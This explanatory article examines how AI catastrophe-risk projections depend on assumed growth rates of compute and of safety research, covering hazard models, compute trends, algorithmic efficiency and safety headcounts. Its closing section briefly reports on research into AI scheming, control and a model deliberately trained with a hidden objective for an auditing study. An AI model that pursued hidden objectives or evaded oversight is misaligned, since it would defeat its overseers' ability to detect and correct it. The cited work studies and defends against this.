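# How AI risk projections depend on the assumed growth of compute and of safety research

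## How growth rates enter a projection of AI risk

A projection of catastrophic AI risk estimates the probability that an extreme outcome, usually an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems, occurs within a stated period. Some researchers ask experts for this estimate. Others build a model from assumptions about how capable AI systems become, how dangerous a system of a given capability is, and how much of that danger safety work removes. Some of these models contain two growth rates, one for the computing power behind AI and one for the research meant to keep capable systems under control. Both compound, so a modest disagreement about either rate can become a large one within five years. How large depends on how the modeller uses the rates, which varies considerably between models.

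### Compute, safety research and compounding

*Compute* means chips, together with the data centres and electricity that run them. Because developers also find methods that reach the same result with less computation, forecasters often work with *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer has twice as many chips as a year ago and a training method that needs half the computation, its effective compute has quadrupled, because last year's method would need four times last year's hardware to match the present result.

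A quantity that grows by the same factor every year has a constant *doubling time*. If that time is D months, the quantity multiplies by 2^(12/D) in a year, so a doubling time of 6 months means a factor of 4 a year. Conversely, D equals 12 × ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so a quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles roughly every nine months.

Safety research has no unit of measurement as obvious as the chip is for compute. The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes three kinds of work in it: alignment, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend; interpretability, which tries to understand what happens inside them; and testing and evaluation. To give safety research a growth rate, a modeller must first choose what to measure, such as the number of researchers, the results they produce, or the danger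 those results remove. These three can grow at different rates.

Longterm Wiki, a machine-assisted wiki, assumes that AI capability grows 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 3.5, and that safety progress grows 1.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5. These rates are assumptions, so they aren't evidence of actual growth, but they illustrate how the gap compounds. At the central values, capability grows about 98-fold in five years and safety about 2.5-fold, so the ratio of capability to safety grows about 39-fold. Other combinations of rates within these ranges give very different results.

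| Growth of the ratio over five years | Capability 1.8× a year | Capability 2.5× a year | Capability 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety 1.5× a year | 2.5 | 13 | 69 |
| Safety 1.2× a year | 7.6 | 39 | 211 |
| Safety 1.0× a year (no progress) | 19 | 98 | 525 |

The result changes by a factor of about 200 between the favourable and unfavourable corners of the table, although neither input rate doubles across its range. The result depends on the *relative growth rate*, which is capability growth divided by safety growth and is about 2.1 a year at the central values. Because this rate is raised to the fifth power, small changes in it change the result a lot.

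### From a gap to a probability

The 39 doesn't account for how large the gap was at the start or include a rule for turning a gap into a chance of catastrophe, so it can't be read as "39 times more dangerous".

Most of the models that supply such a rule use a *hazard rate*, the chance per month of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the *cumulative hazard*, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is P = 1 − e^(−H). Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on international agreements, gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.12, and the probability is about 11 percent, slightly less than 12 because the catastrophe can happen only once. Inverting the formula gives H = −ln(1 − P), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln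 4, about 1.386.

When comparing projections, it matters that the probability of catastrophe rises more slowly with cumulative hazard when it is already high. Doubling a cumulative hazard that gives a 75 percent probability raises the probability to 94 percent, and halving it lowers the probability to 50 percent. Starting from 1 percent, doubling the hazard raises the probability to almost exactly 2 percent. Someone who already thinks catastrophe likely can therefore change a growth rate substantially and see the probability move only a little, even though the cumulative hazard has changed a lot.

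The rule that converts the ratio into a yearly hazard rarely gets much attention, but it can matter as much as the growth rates. The following examples use the wiki's central growth rates and a starting hazard of 0.001 a year, chosen only for illustration. If each doubling of the ratio adds another 0.001 to the yearly hazard, the five-year probability of catastrophe is 1.8 percent. If the hazard rises in proportion to the ratio, the probability is 5 percent, and if it rises with the square of the ratio, 65 percent. All three use the same 39-fold gap. Under the proportional rule, varying the growth rates gives probabilities from 0.8 percent in the most favourable case to 34 percent in the least favourable.

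Gan separates two sources of danger and credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State hazard* accumulates with the time developers spend running a model of a given capability, because a model in use can act against their intentions and has more chances to do so the longer it runs. *Step hazard* accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, such as when developers train a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

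Slowing capability growth increases the total state hazard, which accumulates over time, but leaves the step hazard of each capability gain unchanged. For example, if a gain carries a step hazard of 0.05 and the models in use meanwhile carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 when the gain takes six months and 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 when it takes twelve. In this calculation, delay only adds hazard, so the case for it depends on what safety researchers do with the extra months.

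Gan's model puts that in with a third quantity, *safety knowledge*, S, which is the accumulated result of safety research measured by the hazard it removes:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of capability gain) × e^(−S)

Adding ln 2, about 0.69, to S halves the hazard at a given capability and pace. Models that use both growth rates generally have this form. Capability raises the bracketed term at one rate, knowledge lowers it at another, and the formula for P converts the accumulated result into a probability.

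Gan's scenario covers a *takeoff period* of 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It follows the *full speed* path, in which a developer keeps its usual division of compute and faces no regulation. Compute, which here means installed hardware rather than effective compute, doubles every six months and so grows eightfold over the period. Research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so this growth makes research 2.8 times as fast. But AI models also do the research, and Gan assumes that the last model does it ten times as fast as the first on the same hardware. Together, the two factors make research 28 times as fast by the end of the period.

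Before any protection is counted, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 5.6 a month over 18 months, roughly 1,200-fold. Safety knowledge accumulates steadily over the same period and divides the final rate by a little less than five, leaving 1.2 a month. About three quarters of the period's danger falls in the last three months. A projection of this kind therefore depends heavily on the levels of capability and protection at the very end, which is also the part people know least about. The scenario's risk figures start from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations rather than estimates.

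### Four ways of connecting the rates to the risk

Not every model has Gan's structure. The same two growth rates can do quite different jobs, depending on how the modeller wires them in.

In the simplest models, compute growth affects only the date at which dangerous AI becomes possible. The modeller chooses the level of effective compute that dangerous AI would require and calculates when the trend will reach it. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or five years at a six-month doubling time and ten years at a twelve-month one. The modeller estimates the chance that the dangerous system then causes a catastrophe separately, often by direct judgement. Faster growth raises the risk before a given year by bringing the date forward. It changes the risk per system only if the modeller also makes that risk depend on how many years people have to prepare.

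Compute growth can also support both kinds of research. In Gan's model, a developer divides one stock of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The pace of capability research depends on the amount of compute it gets, but the pace of safety learning, in the baseline, depends on its share of the stock. If the developer never changes the division, growing compute speeds up capability research and leaves safety learning at the same monthly rate. Growth helps safety only if the developer moves the extra compute to safety research, or if the modeller makes safety learning depend on the amount of compute, as Gan does in one variant.

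Suppose that all danger is step hazard, incurred per unit of capability gained, and that safety knowledge also accrues per unit of capability rather than per month. Doubling the speed of progress then halves the time to every milestone but leaves the total probability of harm unchanged. Few people would defend this as a literal description, but it shows that the case for slowing down depends on some of the danger or some of the protection accumulating with time rather than with capability.

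In models of competition, the growth rate is a result rather than an input. Firms or countries choose how fast to go by weighing the prize for finishing first against the risk of a catastrophe that would hit all of them. Better safety research may change the speed they choose, and going faster can undo part of the safety gained. It therefore makes little sense to vary the growth rate directly in such a model. Modelers instead vary the prize, the number of competitors or the productivity of safety research, and calculate the growth rate that results.

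### Sensitivity analysis, and what refitting hides

A *sensitivity analysis* changes a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. The simplest kind changes one input at a time. In the table of ratios above, when safety progress is held at 1.2-fold a year, the ratio ranges from 7.6 to 211 across the range of capability growth, a factor of 28. When capability growth is held at 2.5-fold a year, the ratio ranges from 13 to 98 across the range of safety progress, a factor of 7.6. Capability growth appears to be the more influential input, but partly because the wiki gives it a wider range. This kind of ranking depends on how uncertain the modeller assumes each input is.

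The same method can isolate the effect of compute growth within a larger model. Gan calculates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that if a developer halves the share of compute it gives to capability research, the takeoff period ends 4.1 months later if compute doubles every six months and 7.5 months later if compute does not grow. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed developer reaches each later stage when hardware is more plentiful.

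Changing one input at a time cannot show what happens when several are wrong together. To study this, modellers use *Monte Carlo* analysis. They give every input a probability distribution, then run the model thousands of times, each time with values drawn at random from those distributions. The output is a spread of results instead of a single number. If the wiki's two ranges are treated as 90 percent intervals, bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and the two rates vary independently, then 90 percent of draws give a five-year ratio between roughly 5 and 250. That is narrower than the span from 2.5 to 525 in the table because both rates are seldom near the extremes of their ranges at once.

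The assumption that the two growth rates are independent is questionable, because AI systems that speed up capability research may speed up safety research too. If the two rates are perfectly correlated, the interval shrinks to between 19 and 69, even though the range of each input is unchanged. A Monte Carlo result depends on every judgement behind its input distributions, including whether they are linked, although it can look more objective than a single guess.

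Refitting the model after changing a growth assumption is a less obvious pitfall. Gan labels the scenario's inputs by origin: some are targets taken from the AI Futures Project, some are assumptions, and others are fitted, which means Gan adjusts them until the model reproduces the targets. One of the targets is a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, so a model refitted to that target will give 75 percent again whatever growth rate the modeller assumes.

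One of Gan's robustness checks shows how this can mislead. It lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 36 while compute still doubles every six months, so compute grows 64-fold instead of eightfold. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in both versions because Gan refitted the hazard scale, among other things. The equal risks therefore don't show that the length of takeoff, or the growth of compute during it, makes no difference to the danger. The final model's state hazard, before any protection, is 2.8 a month in the short version and 9.1 in the long one.

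Gan varies the productivity of safety research both with and without refitting the dangers of the AI models. Suppose a month of research produces half as much safety knowledge as the scenario assumes. If the models' dangers are held fixed, the full-speed risk rises from 75 to 93.5 percent. With refitting, it stays at 75 percent, but only because the refitted models are less dangerous to begin with. Refitting makes sense for someone who wants to compare policies while keeping an agreed view of the overall risk, since every version must then start from the same level of risk.

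The choice between holding the models' dangers fixed and refitting can still reverse a conclusion. Gan tests a cap on the monthly hazard, which the developer meets by slowing down and moving the freed compute into safety research. At half productivity and with the dangers held fixed, the cap lowers the risk from 93.5 to 88.1 percent. After refitting, it raises the risk from 75 to 81.6 percent, because the lower monthly hazard lasts for so many more months that the total risk is higher than at full speed.

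## How fast effective compute grows

Forecasters' growth rates for AI compute range from 2.5-fold to more than 30-fold a year. Much of the spread arises because the rates measure different things. Some track the compute used in the largest training run, while others track a developer's total stock, which also runs experiments and serves customers. Others track algorithmic efficiency, the gain from better methods. Effective compute combines hardware with this gain, so it grows faster than either.

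Modellers sometimes apply the growth rate of one of these quantities to another. Gan's six-month doubling time comes from a 2022 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues of training runs, but the model applies it to all the compute the developer has installed. The rate is about right for installed compute too.

### Training runs and hardware

Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI, a research institute. According to its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. In a summary of its findings, the institute gives a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x a year and lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run.

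Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. The cost of training rises 3.5x a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives growth of 5.2x a year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that if the 5x-a-year trend continues to 2030, training runs will use roughly 3,000 times today's compute. Five years of growth would give about 1,000-fold at 4x a year and about 7,800-fold at 6x, so even the field's best-measured rate leaves a wide range of projections. Growth in a given year can also fall below the average since 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, observes that capabilities improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

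The clearest evidence on a developer's total stock of compute comes from OpenAI, the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power understates the growth in compute because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI therefore converts power into H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100 (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). On this measure, the stock grew from 103,000 to 386,000 to about 1.74 million over the same period, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the last figure. That is roughly 17-fold growth in two years, or 4x a year.

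Not all of that hardware is used for research. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training and half to serving users. Research and training had a larger share in 2024, so the compute used to develop new models must have grown more slowly than the total. If that share had been two thirds in 2024, for example, research and training compute would have grown about 3.4x in 2025 while the total grew 4.5x. The smaller number is the better measure of the input to AI research.

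The world's supply of AI computing power grows more slowly still. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was about 6x a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, assumed that the world's total stock would grow 2.25x a year until the end of 2027. Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's because they have taken a larger share of its chips.

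### The dispute over algorithmic efficiency

Better methods have two effects that are easy to confuse. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes an access effect, which lets a developer reach an existing level of performance with less investment, from a performance effect, which lets a developer with a fixed budget reach a higher level. The proportion of compute that an improvement saves seems to depend on scale, so a researcher can't simply measure one effect and infer the other. This explains a good part of the disagreement.

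The older figure of about 3x a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They used data from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text before developers refine it. Epoch AI gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5x to 64x, recalculated on newer data. The essay also concedes a flaw in an earlier statistical model of this kind, which treated every developer's methods as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could change the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

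Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the contribution of methods from that of compute. They first placed 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Then they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the capability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k they needed families of models that shared a recipe and differed in size. They had enough data on only three, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute that a given capability requires fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), about 6, each year.

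Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small error in it changes the estimate greatly. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20x. Statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1x (no progress) and 50x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on catastrophic risk from AI. The analysis measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a dozen levels on a benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that set new records for low training compute. The median rate of decline is 16× a year. A weighted mean, with weights the author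 chose by judgement, is 57×.

This counts gains that the two papers by Ho and colleagues leave out or try to remove, including those from training after the initial stage and from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. A follower can distill a larger model only after someone has trained it, so distillation helps followers catch up more than it advances the frontier.

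The method is also very sensitive to individual models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives slopes for single capability levels that range from 2x to about 30,000x a year. The steepest slope begins with Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with a small fraction of the estimated compute. The slope is that steep because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because training methods improved tenfold in a week. A critic in the comments suspected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model accounted for the whole result, but when the author removed both, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted mean fell only to 44x. The critic withdrew that objection but kept others, including that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and that newer models make up for using less compute in training by using more when they answer.

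| Estimate of algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Growth a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up, 2023–2025, with later training | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x around an overall guess of 20x |
| Epoch AI's essay | All training, a personal best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x |

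The ranges in the four rows overlap so much that they barely contradict one another. The second and fourth rows are the relevant ones for projecting what the leading developer can build. The catch-up rate belongs in a separate model of how soon people with smaller budgets can afford a dangerous capability.

Multiplying efficiency by hardware is also difficult because the two may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. According to Epoch AI's summary of the experiments, the transformer needs 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold, though the experiments stop five orders of magnitude short of that. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from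 the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale.

If that is right, much of the progress that researchers attribute to a steady stream of new ideas comes from running a few old ideas on more hardware. Efficiency growth would then slow whenever hardware growth slowed, and a modeller who treats the two rates as independent would underestimate the effect of a compute limit. The essay's other explanation, that developers have greatly improved their training data, depends less on hardware. Its author thinks both matter but isn't sure that together they account for the measured rates.

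### Effective compute over 18 months

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual growth at 5x for training compute and 2x to 6x for algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to 10x to 30x for effective compute. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues offers a rough check. Frontier capability rises 0.55 units a year on that scale. With methods held constant, the same rise would require multiplying compute by e^(0.55/k) each year, where k is the capability gained per unit of the natural log of compute. The multiplier is about 26x with k at 0.168, about 16x with the k of Llama 2, and about 100x with that of Llama 3.1.

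The following table carries these rates through the 18-month takeoff period of Gan's scenario.

| Growth a year | Doubling time in months | Growth over 18 months | One way to arrive at the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 6.0 | 8-fold | Hardware only: Gan's assumption, and OpenAI's recent growth |
| 10x | 3.6 | 32-fold | Training compute 5x, efficiency 2x |
| 15x | 3.1 | 58-fold | Training compute 5x, efficiency 3x |
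| 30x | 2.4 | 164-fold | Training compute 5x, efficiency 6x |

The top and bottom rows differ 20-fold mostly because they use different definitions. Gan's model represents better methods separately, through the speed at which AI models do research, so replacing its 4x with 30x and changing nothing else would count those methods twice. The research group EleutherAI models whether people can keep overseeing AI that builds AI. Its model tracks AI labour instead of compute and has that labour grow tenfold in about 1.4 years, or roughly 12-fold in 18 months.

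### From compute to capability

More compute speeds up research, but rarely in proportion. Economists describe the relationship with an elasticity, ε, where research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power ε. The square-root rule in Gan's scenario is an elasticity of 0.5, which gives the 2.8-fold speed-up from hardware. The same hardware would make research 1.7 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.25 and eight times as fast with an elasticity of 1.

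The dispute over hardware growth makes little difference by comparison. At an elasticity of 0.5, hardware growth of 2.5x a year gives a 2.0x speed-up over 18 months, and growth of 5x a year gives 3.3x. The elasticity is less well supported than the hardware growth rate, since Gan lists it as an illustrative parameter rather than a measurement.

The other contribution comes from AI models that do the research themselves. Whether this feedback accelerates or dies out depends on what Epoch AI's essay calls the returns to software research, r. Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency supplies more than enough extra AI labour to produce the next one, so each doubling comes faster than the last. If r is below 1, the doublings slow down. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

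Some of those estimates assume that efficiency grew 3x a year. If it grew 10x, the same researchers produced about twice as many doublings in the same time, so r should be about twice as high and runaway progress looks considerably more likely. But if much of the efficiency growth came from using more hardware, as the transformer experiments suggest, the researchers contributed less and r should come down again. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which reviews past algorithmic advances, supports the second correction. It found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from small versions. The essay's author now thinks a runaway is somewhat less likely than before, but still puts the chance of an extreme version, in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year, at about 15 percent.

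Compared with these growth factors, the usual measures of capability seem to rise modestly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen steadily by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The formula of Ho and colleagues implies a steady rise because capability in it depends on the logarithm of compute, so multiplying compute by the same factor every year adds the same number of points every year.

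The same progress can look much faster when measured by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Ho and colleagues relate their capability scores to this measure, and by their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year makes the tasks 7.6 times longer each year. It is unclear from the data whether the hazard rate should follow the capability score, which rises slowly, or task length, which grows exponentially.

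A logarithmic index also makes acceleration look smaller than it is. Ho and colleagues find that the frontier's yearly gain roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. With k at 0.168, this implies that effective compute grew 8x a year before the change and 60x a year after it. The 60x figure is probably too high, because k comes from Llama models that predate reasoning training. The acceleration itself is also uncertain, because the same test falsely detected one 38 percent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

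### How long takeoff lasts

Gan's main scenario uses a single estimate of 18 months from the AI Futures Project. A single value is a weak basis for a risk estimate because hardware growth compounds for as long as takeoff lasts.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, from January 2023, calculates the length of takeoff instead. Davidson wrote it at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the blog Astral Codex Ten describes how it works. Its takeoff starts when AI could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and ends when AI could do all of them. This starting point is earlier than Gan's. Davidson estimates that AI at the end needs between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute as AI at the start, most likely about 10,000 times. He expects effective compute to grow about tenfold a year at first. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years.

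Two feedback loops shorten this. Impressive AI attracts investment, which buys more chips, and AI takes over a growing share of the research. Davidson illustrates the strength of the second loop with a rough calculation, which assumes that doubling software efficiency takes 4 million researcher-years by the time AI matches human researchers. The hardware that trained such a system could run about 100 million copies of it, which would finish the work within about a month.

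Bottlenecks slow this growth. Training runs take months and chip factories take years to build, and even a million AI researchers couldn't speed up either one. Davidson represents this with a standard economic parameter for how easily one input can replace another, which he sets at a value typical of comparable industries. With that value, his model projects that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to being able to do all of them, and another 1 to 12 months to far surpass people.

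Davidson ran the model, which has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, with thousands of different settings, and Astral Codex Ten tried the interactive version. Changing the amount of compute required for human-level AI changed when it arrived, but the late acceleration remained. Removing the acceleration required stronger assumptions, for instance that extra researchers add almost nothing because they get in one another's way.

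The initial growth rate matters too. Without any feedback, a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute closes in 3.4 years at 15x a year and in 2.7 years at 30x. The size of the gap is a larger source of uncertainty, because at Davidson's tenfold a year, closing it would take between one and nine years depending on its size.

### What could slow the growth

Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030. The largest developers will find this harder than the industry as a whole, because their share of the world's compute can't exceed 100%. If a developer's hardware grows 4x a year and the world's grows 2.5x, the developer's share rises by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, a group of developers that used a quarter of the world's AI compute would need all of it within three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the leading developers can keep outgrowing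 the world for now, but that their growth may depend on total chip production within a few years.

Production could speed up in turn, but this would require more spending. The industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If it kept tripling that budget each year, it would spend $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than the entire industry invests today. Higher spending has supplied most of the growth in training compute, and cheaper chips alone would fall far short of replacing it. If spending stayed constant, the recent gain in performance per dollar would support growth of about 1.5x a year.

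Construction also limits growth. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's planned Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the capacity of the largest site will grow a little over twofold a year, well short of the 5x trend, and developers will have to spread training over several sites or train for longer to keep up.

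The two-year construction time is also longer than an 18-month takeoff. Nearly all the large sites a developer could use during the takeoff would already be under construction when it began, so AI that suddenly made research much faster could do little to increase the hardware supply in time. This gives some support to models in which compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of AI capability. It also means that a fast takeoff would have to come mainly from better methods, the part of effective compute whose growth rate is least certain.

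## How fast safety research grows, and what it buys

Researchers have counted the inputs to safety research, such as people and compute, and its outputs, such as papers. A risk model requires an estimate of how much protection this research gives, but Gan notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Modellers therefore have to assume that protection grows at the same rate as something they can count, or start from a judgement about risk and work backwards.

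### People and papers

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2022. Their number grew 26 percent a year over that period, compared with 21 percent a year on an exponential curve fitted to the data since 2010. Another 500 or so people worked on policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 100.

These figures are estimates of staff at some 115 organisations, based largely on their websites. They leave out academics who study safety outside safety organisations, and many Chinese groups. They can also be wrong for the organisations they include. The estimate for the Center for Human-Compatible AI was 10 researchers, but one of its members counted about 18. The policy figure is probably too high for some broad research centres, where only part of the staff work on advanced AI. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety.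 Headcounts Don’t*, reckons that everyone who works on safety at the companies that build the models might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the number of people working on AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019, and classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. The number more than doubled each year on average, from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022 and 744 in 2025. Two of the three conferences have already accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. The total number of accepted papers grew by 29 percent a year, so safety's share rose more slowly, by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

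Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew about 15-fold while the staff of safety organisations doubled. Most of the difference probably comes from researchers outside those organisations. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. Some of the growth may also be relabelling, if researchers now describe as safety what they would once have called robustness. The count excludes preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

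Safety research grows more slowly under a broader definition. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, while the conference count finds only 215 papers between 2019 and 2023. The yearly number of articles in ETO's count grew 312 percent over the period, or about 33 percent a year, but they still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. Growth also varies by country. In ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, articles with American authors grew 66 percent, or about 11 percent a year, and those with Chinese authors grew 365 percent, or about 36 percent a year.

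Each of these could serve as the growth rate of safety in a simple model. The last column of the table below shows the result of combining each with Longterm Wiki's assumed 2.5-fold yearly growth in capability.

| What the count covers | Period | Growth a year | Growth of the capability-to-safety ratio over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with American authors, broad definition | 2019–2024 | 1.11x | 59-fold |
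| Technical staff at safety organisations | 2022–2025 | 1.26x | 31-fold |
| Articles worldwide, broad definition | 2018–2023 | 1.33x | 24-fold |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019–2025 | 2.1x | 2.5-fold |

A modeller would conclude that safety research nearly keeps up if they measured its growth by conference papers, but that it falls far behind if they measured it by staff. The wiki assumes 1.2-fold growth, which is close to the staff figure.

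Funding is harder to trace, because the acknowledgements in the papers from the conference count show who paid for the research but not how much. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy appears in 120 papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder appears in 10.

### The share of compute

Gan assumes that a developer at full speed gives 5 percent of its compute to safety research, 50 percent to capability research and 45 percent to customers, and calls these shares illustrative. Developers have disclosed little data to check these shares against. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how developers allocate compute, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026),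 Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research and development compute for safety between 13 and 20 July.

Gan's 5 percent is a share of all compute, including what serves customers, while Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute. Research uses 55 percent of Gan's total, so the 5 percent is about 9 percent of research compute (5/55), or about 1.5 times the share Anthropic reported. If Anthropic also uses 55 percent of its compute for research, its 6 percent is 3.3 percent of its total compute.

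This difference has a fairly small effect in the model. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a developer learns from studying the models it already runs, and that the other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute. Reducing that share from 5 to 3.3 percent would therefore slow learning by only 9 percent. However, the square root is another illustrative assumption, and the disclosure is one company's own estimate for a single week.

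It's also unclear what counts as safety research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, which a regulator would find very hard to separate. It proposes a minimum share of compute for safety that would start at about 5 percent and might later rise to 25 percent. The starting share is low enough to tolerate even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would have to publish the results, so any capability research they did with that compute would help their competitors too.

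In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run and publish the totals. This would provide figures over time instead of a single snapshot, but someone would still have to decide how to label each job.

A developer's reported safety share can depend heavily on whether it counts monitoring as safety research. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports an overhead several times larger than the share Anthropic gives to safety work. But monitoring has to keep running, and may make today's models less dangerous while it does, whereas safety knowledge in Gan's sense keeps protecting later models after the research is finished. A developer that counted monitoring as safety research could therefore report a sharp rise in its safety share without its safety knowledge growing any faster.

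### From research to protection

Gan fits a rate of protection to the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk and gets 8.3 percent of later hazard removed per month. If that rate holds for a year, protection grows 2.8-fold, compared with the 1.2-fold growth that the wiki assumes for safety. Neither figure is based on observations of how safety research changed the danger of a model.

More papers could bring much more protection, or hardly any if several groups solve the same problem or solve problems that have little to do with losing control of AI. Of the 2,328 conference papers, 34 are on scheming and deception, 9 are on AI control, which tries to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, and 5 are on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. These make up about 2 percent of the papers, which understates the relevant work because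 larger subfields such as interpretability and alignment training also bear on loss of control. Still, the total number of papers is a poor measure of how much of the field addresses this danger.

Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers, and researchers have tried to measure its progress in ways that come closer to measuring protection than counting papers does. One measure is how much of a model's behaviour they can explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps a model took to reach particular answers. They judged that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only part of the computation.

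A blind audit tests whether such understanding is useful. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. This kind of test comes closer to measuring protection, because a developer that finds a dangerous objective can act on it. But the successful teams also searched the training data, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone, and the experiment tested only one planted objective.

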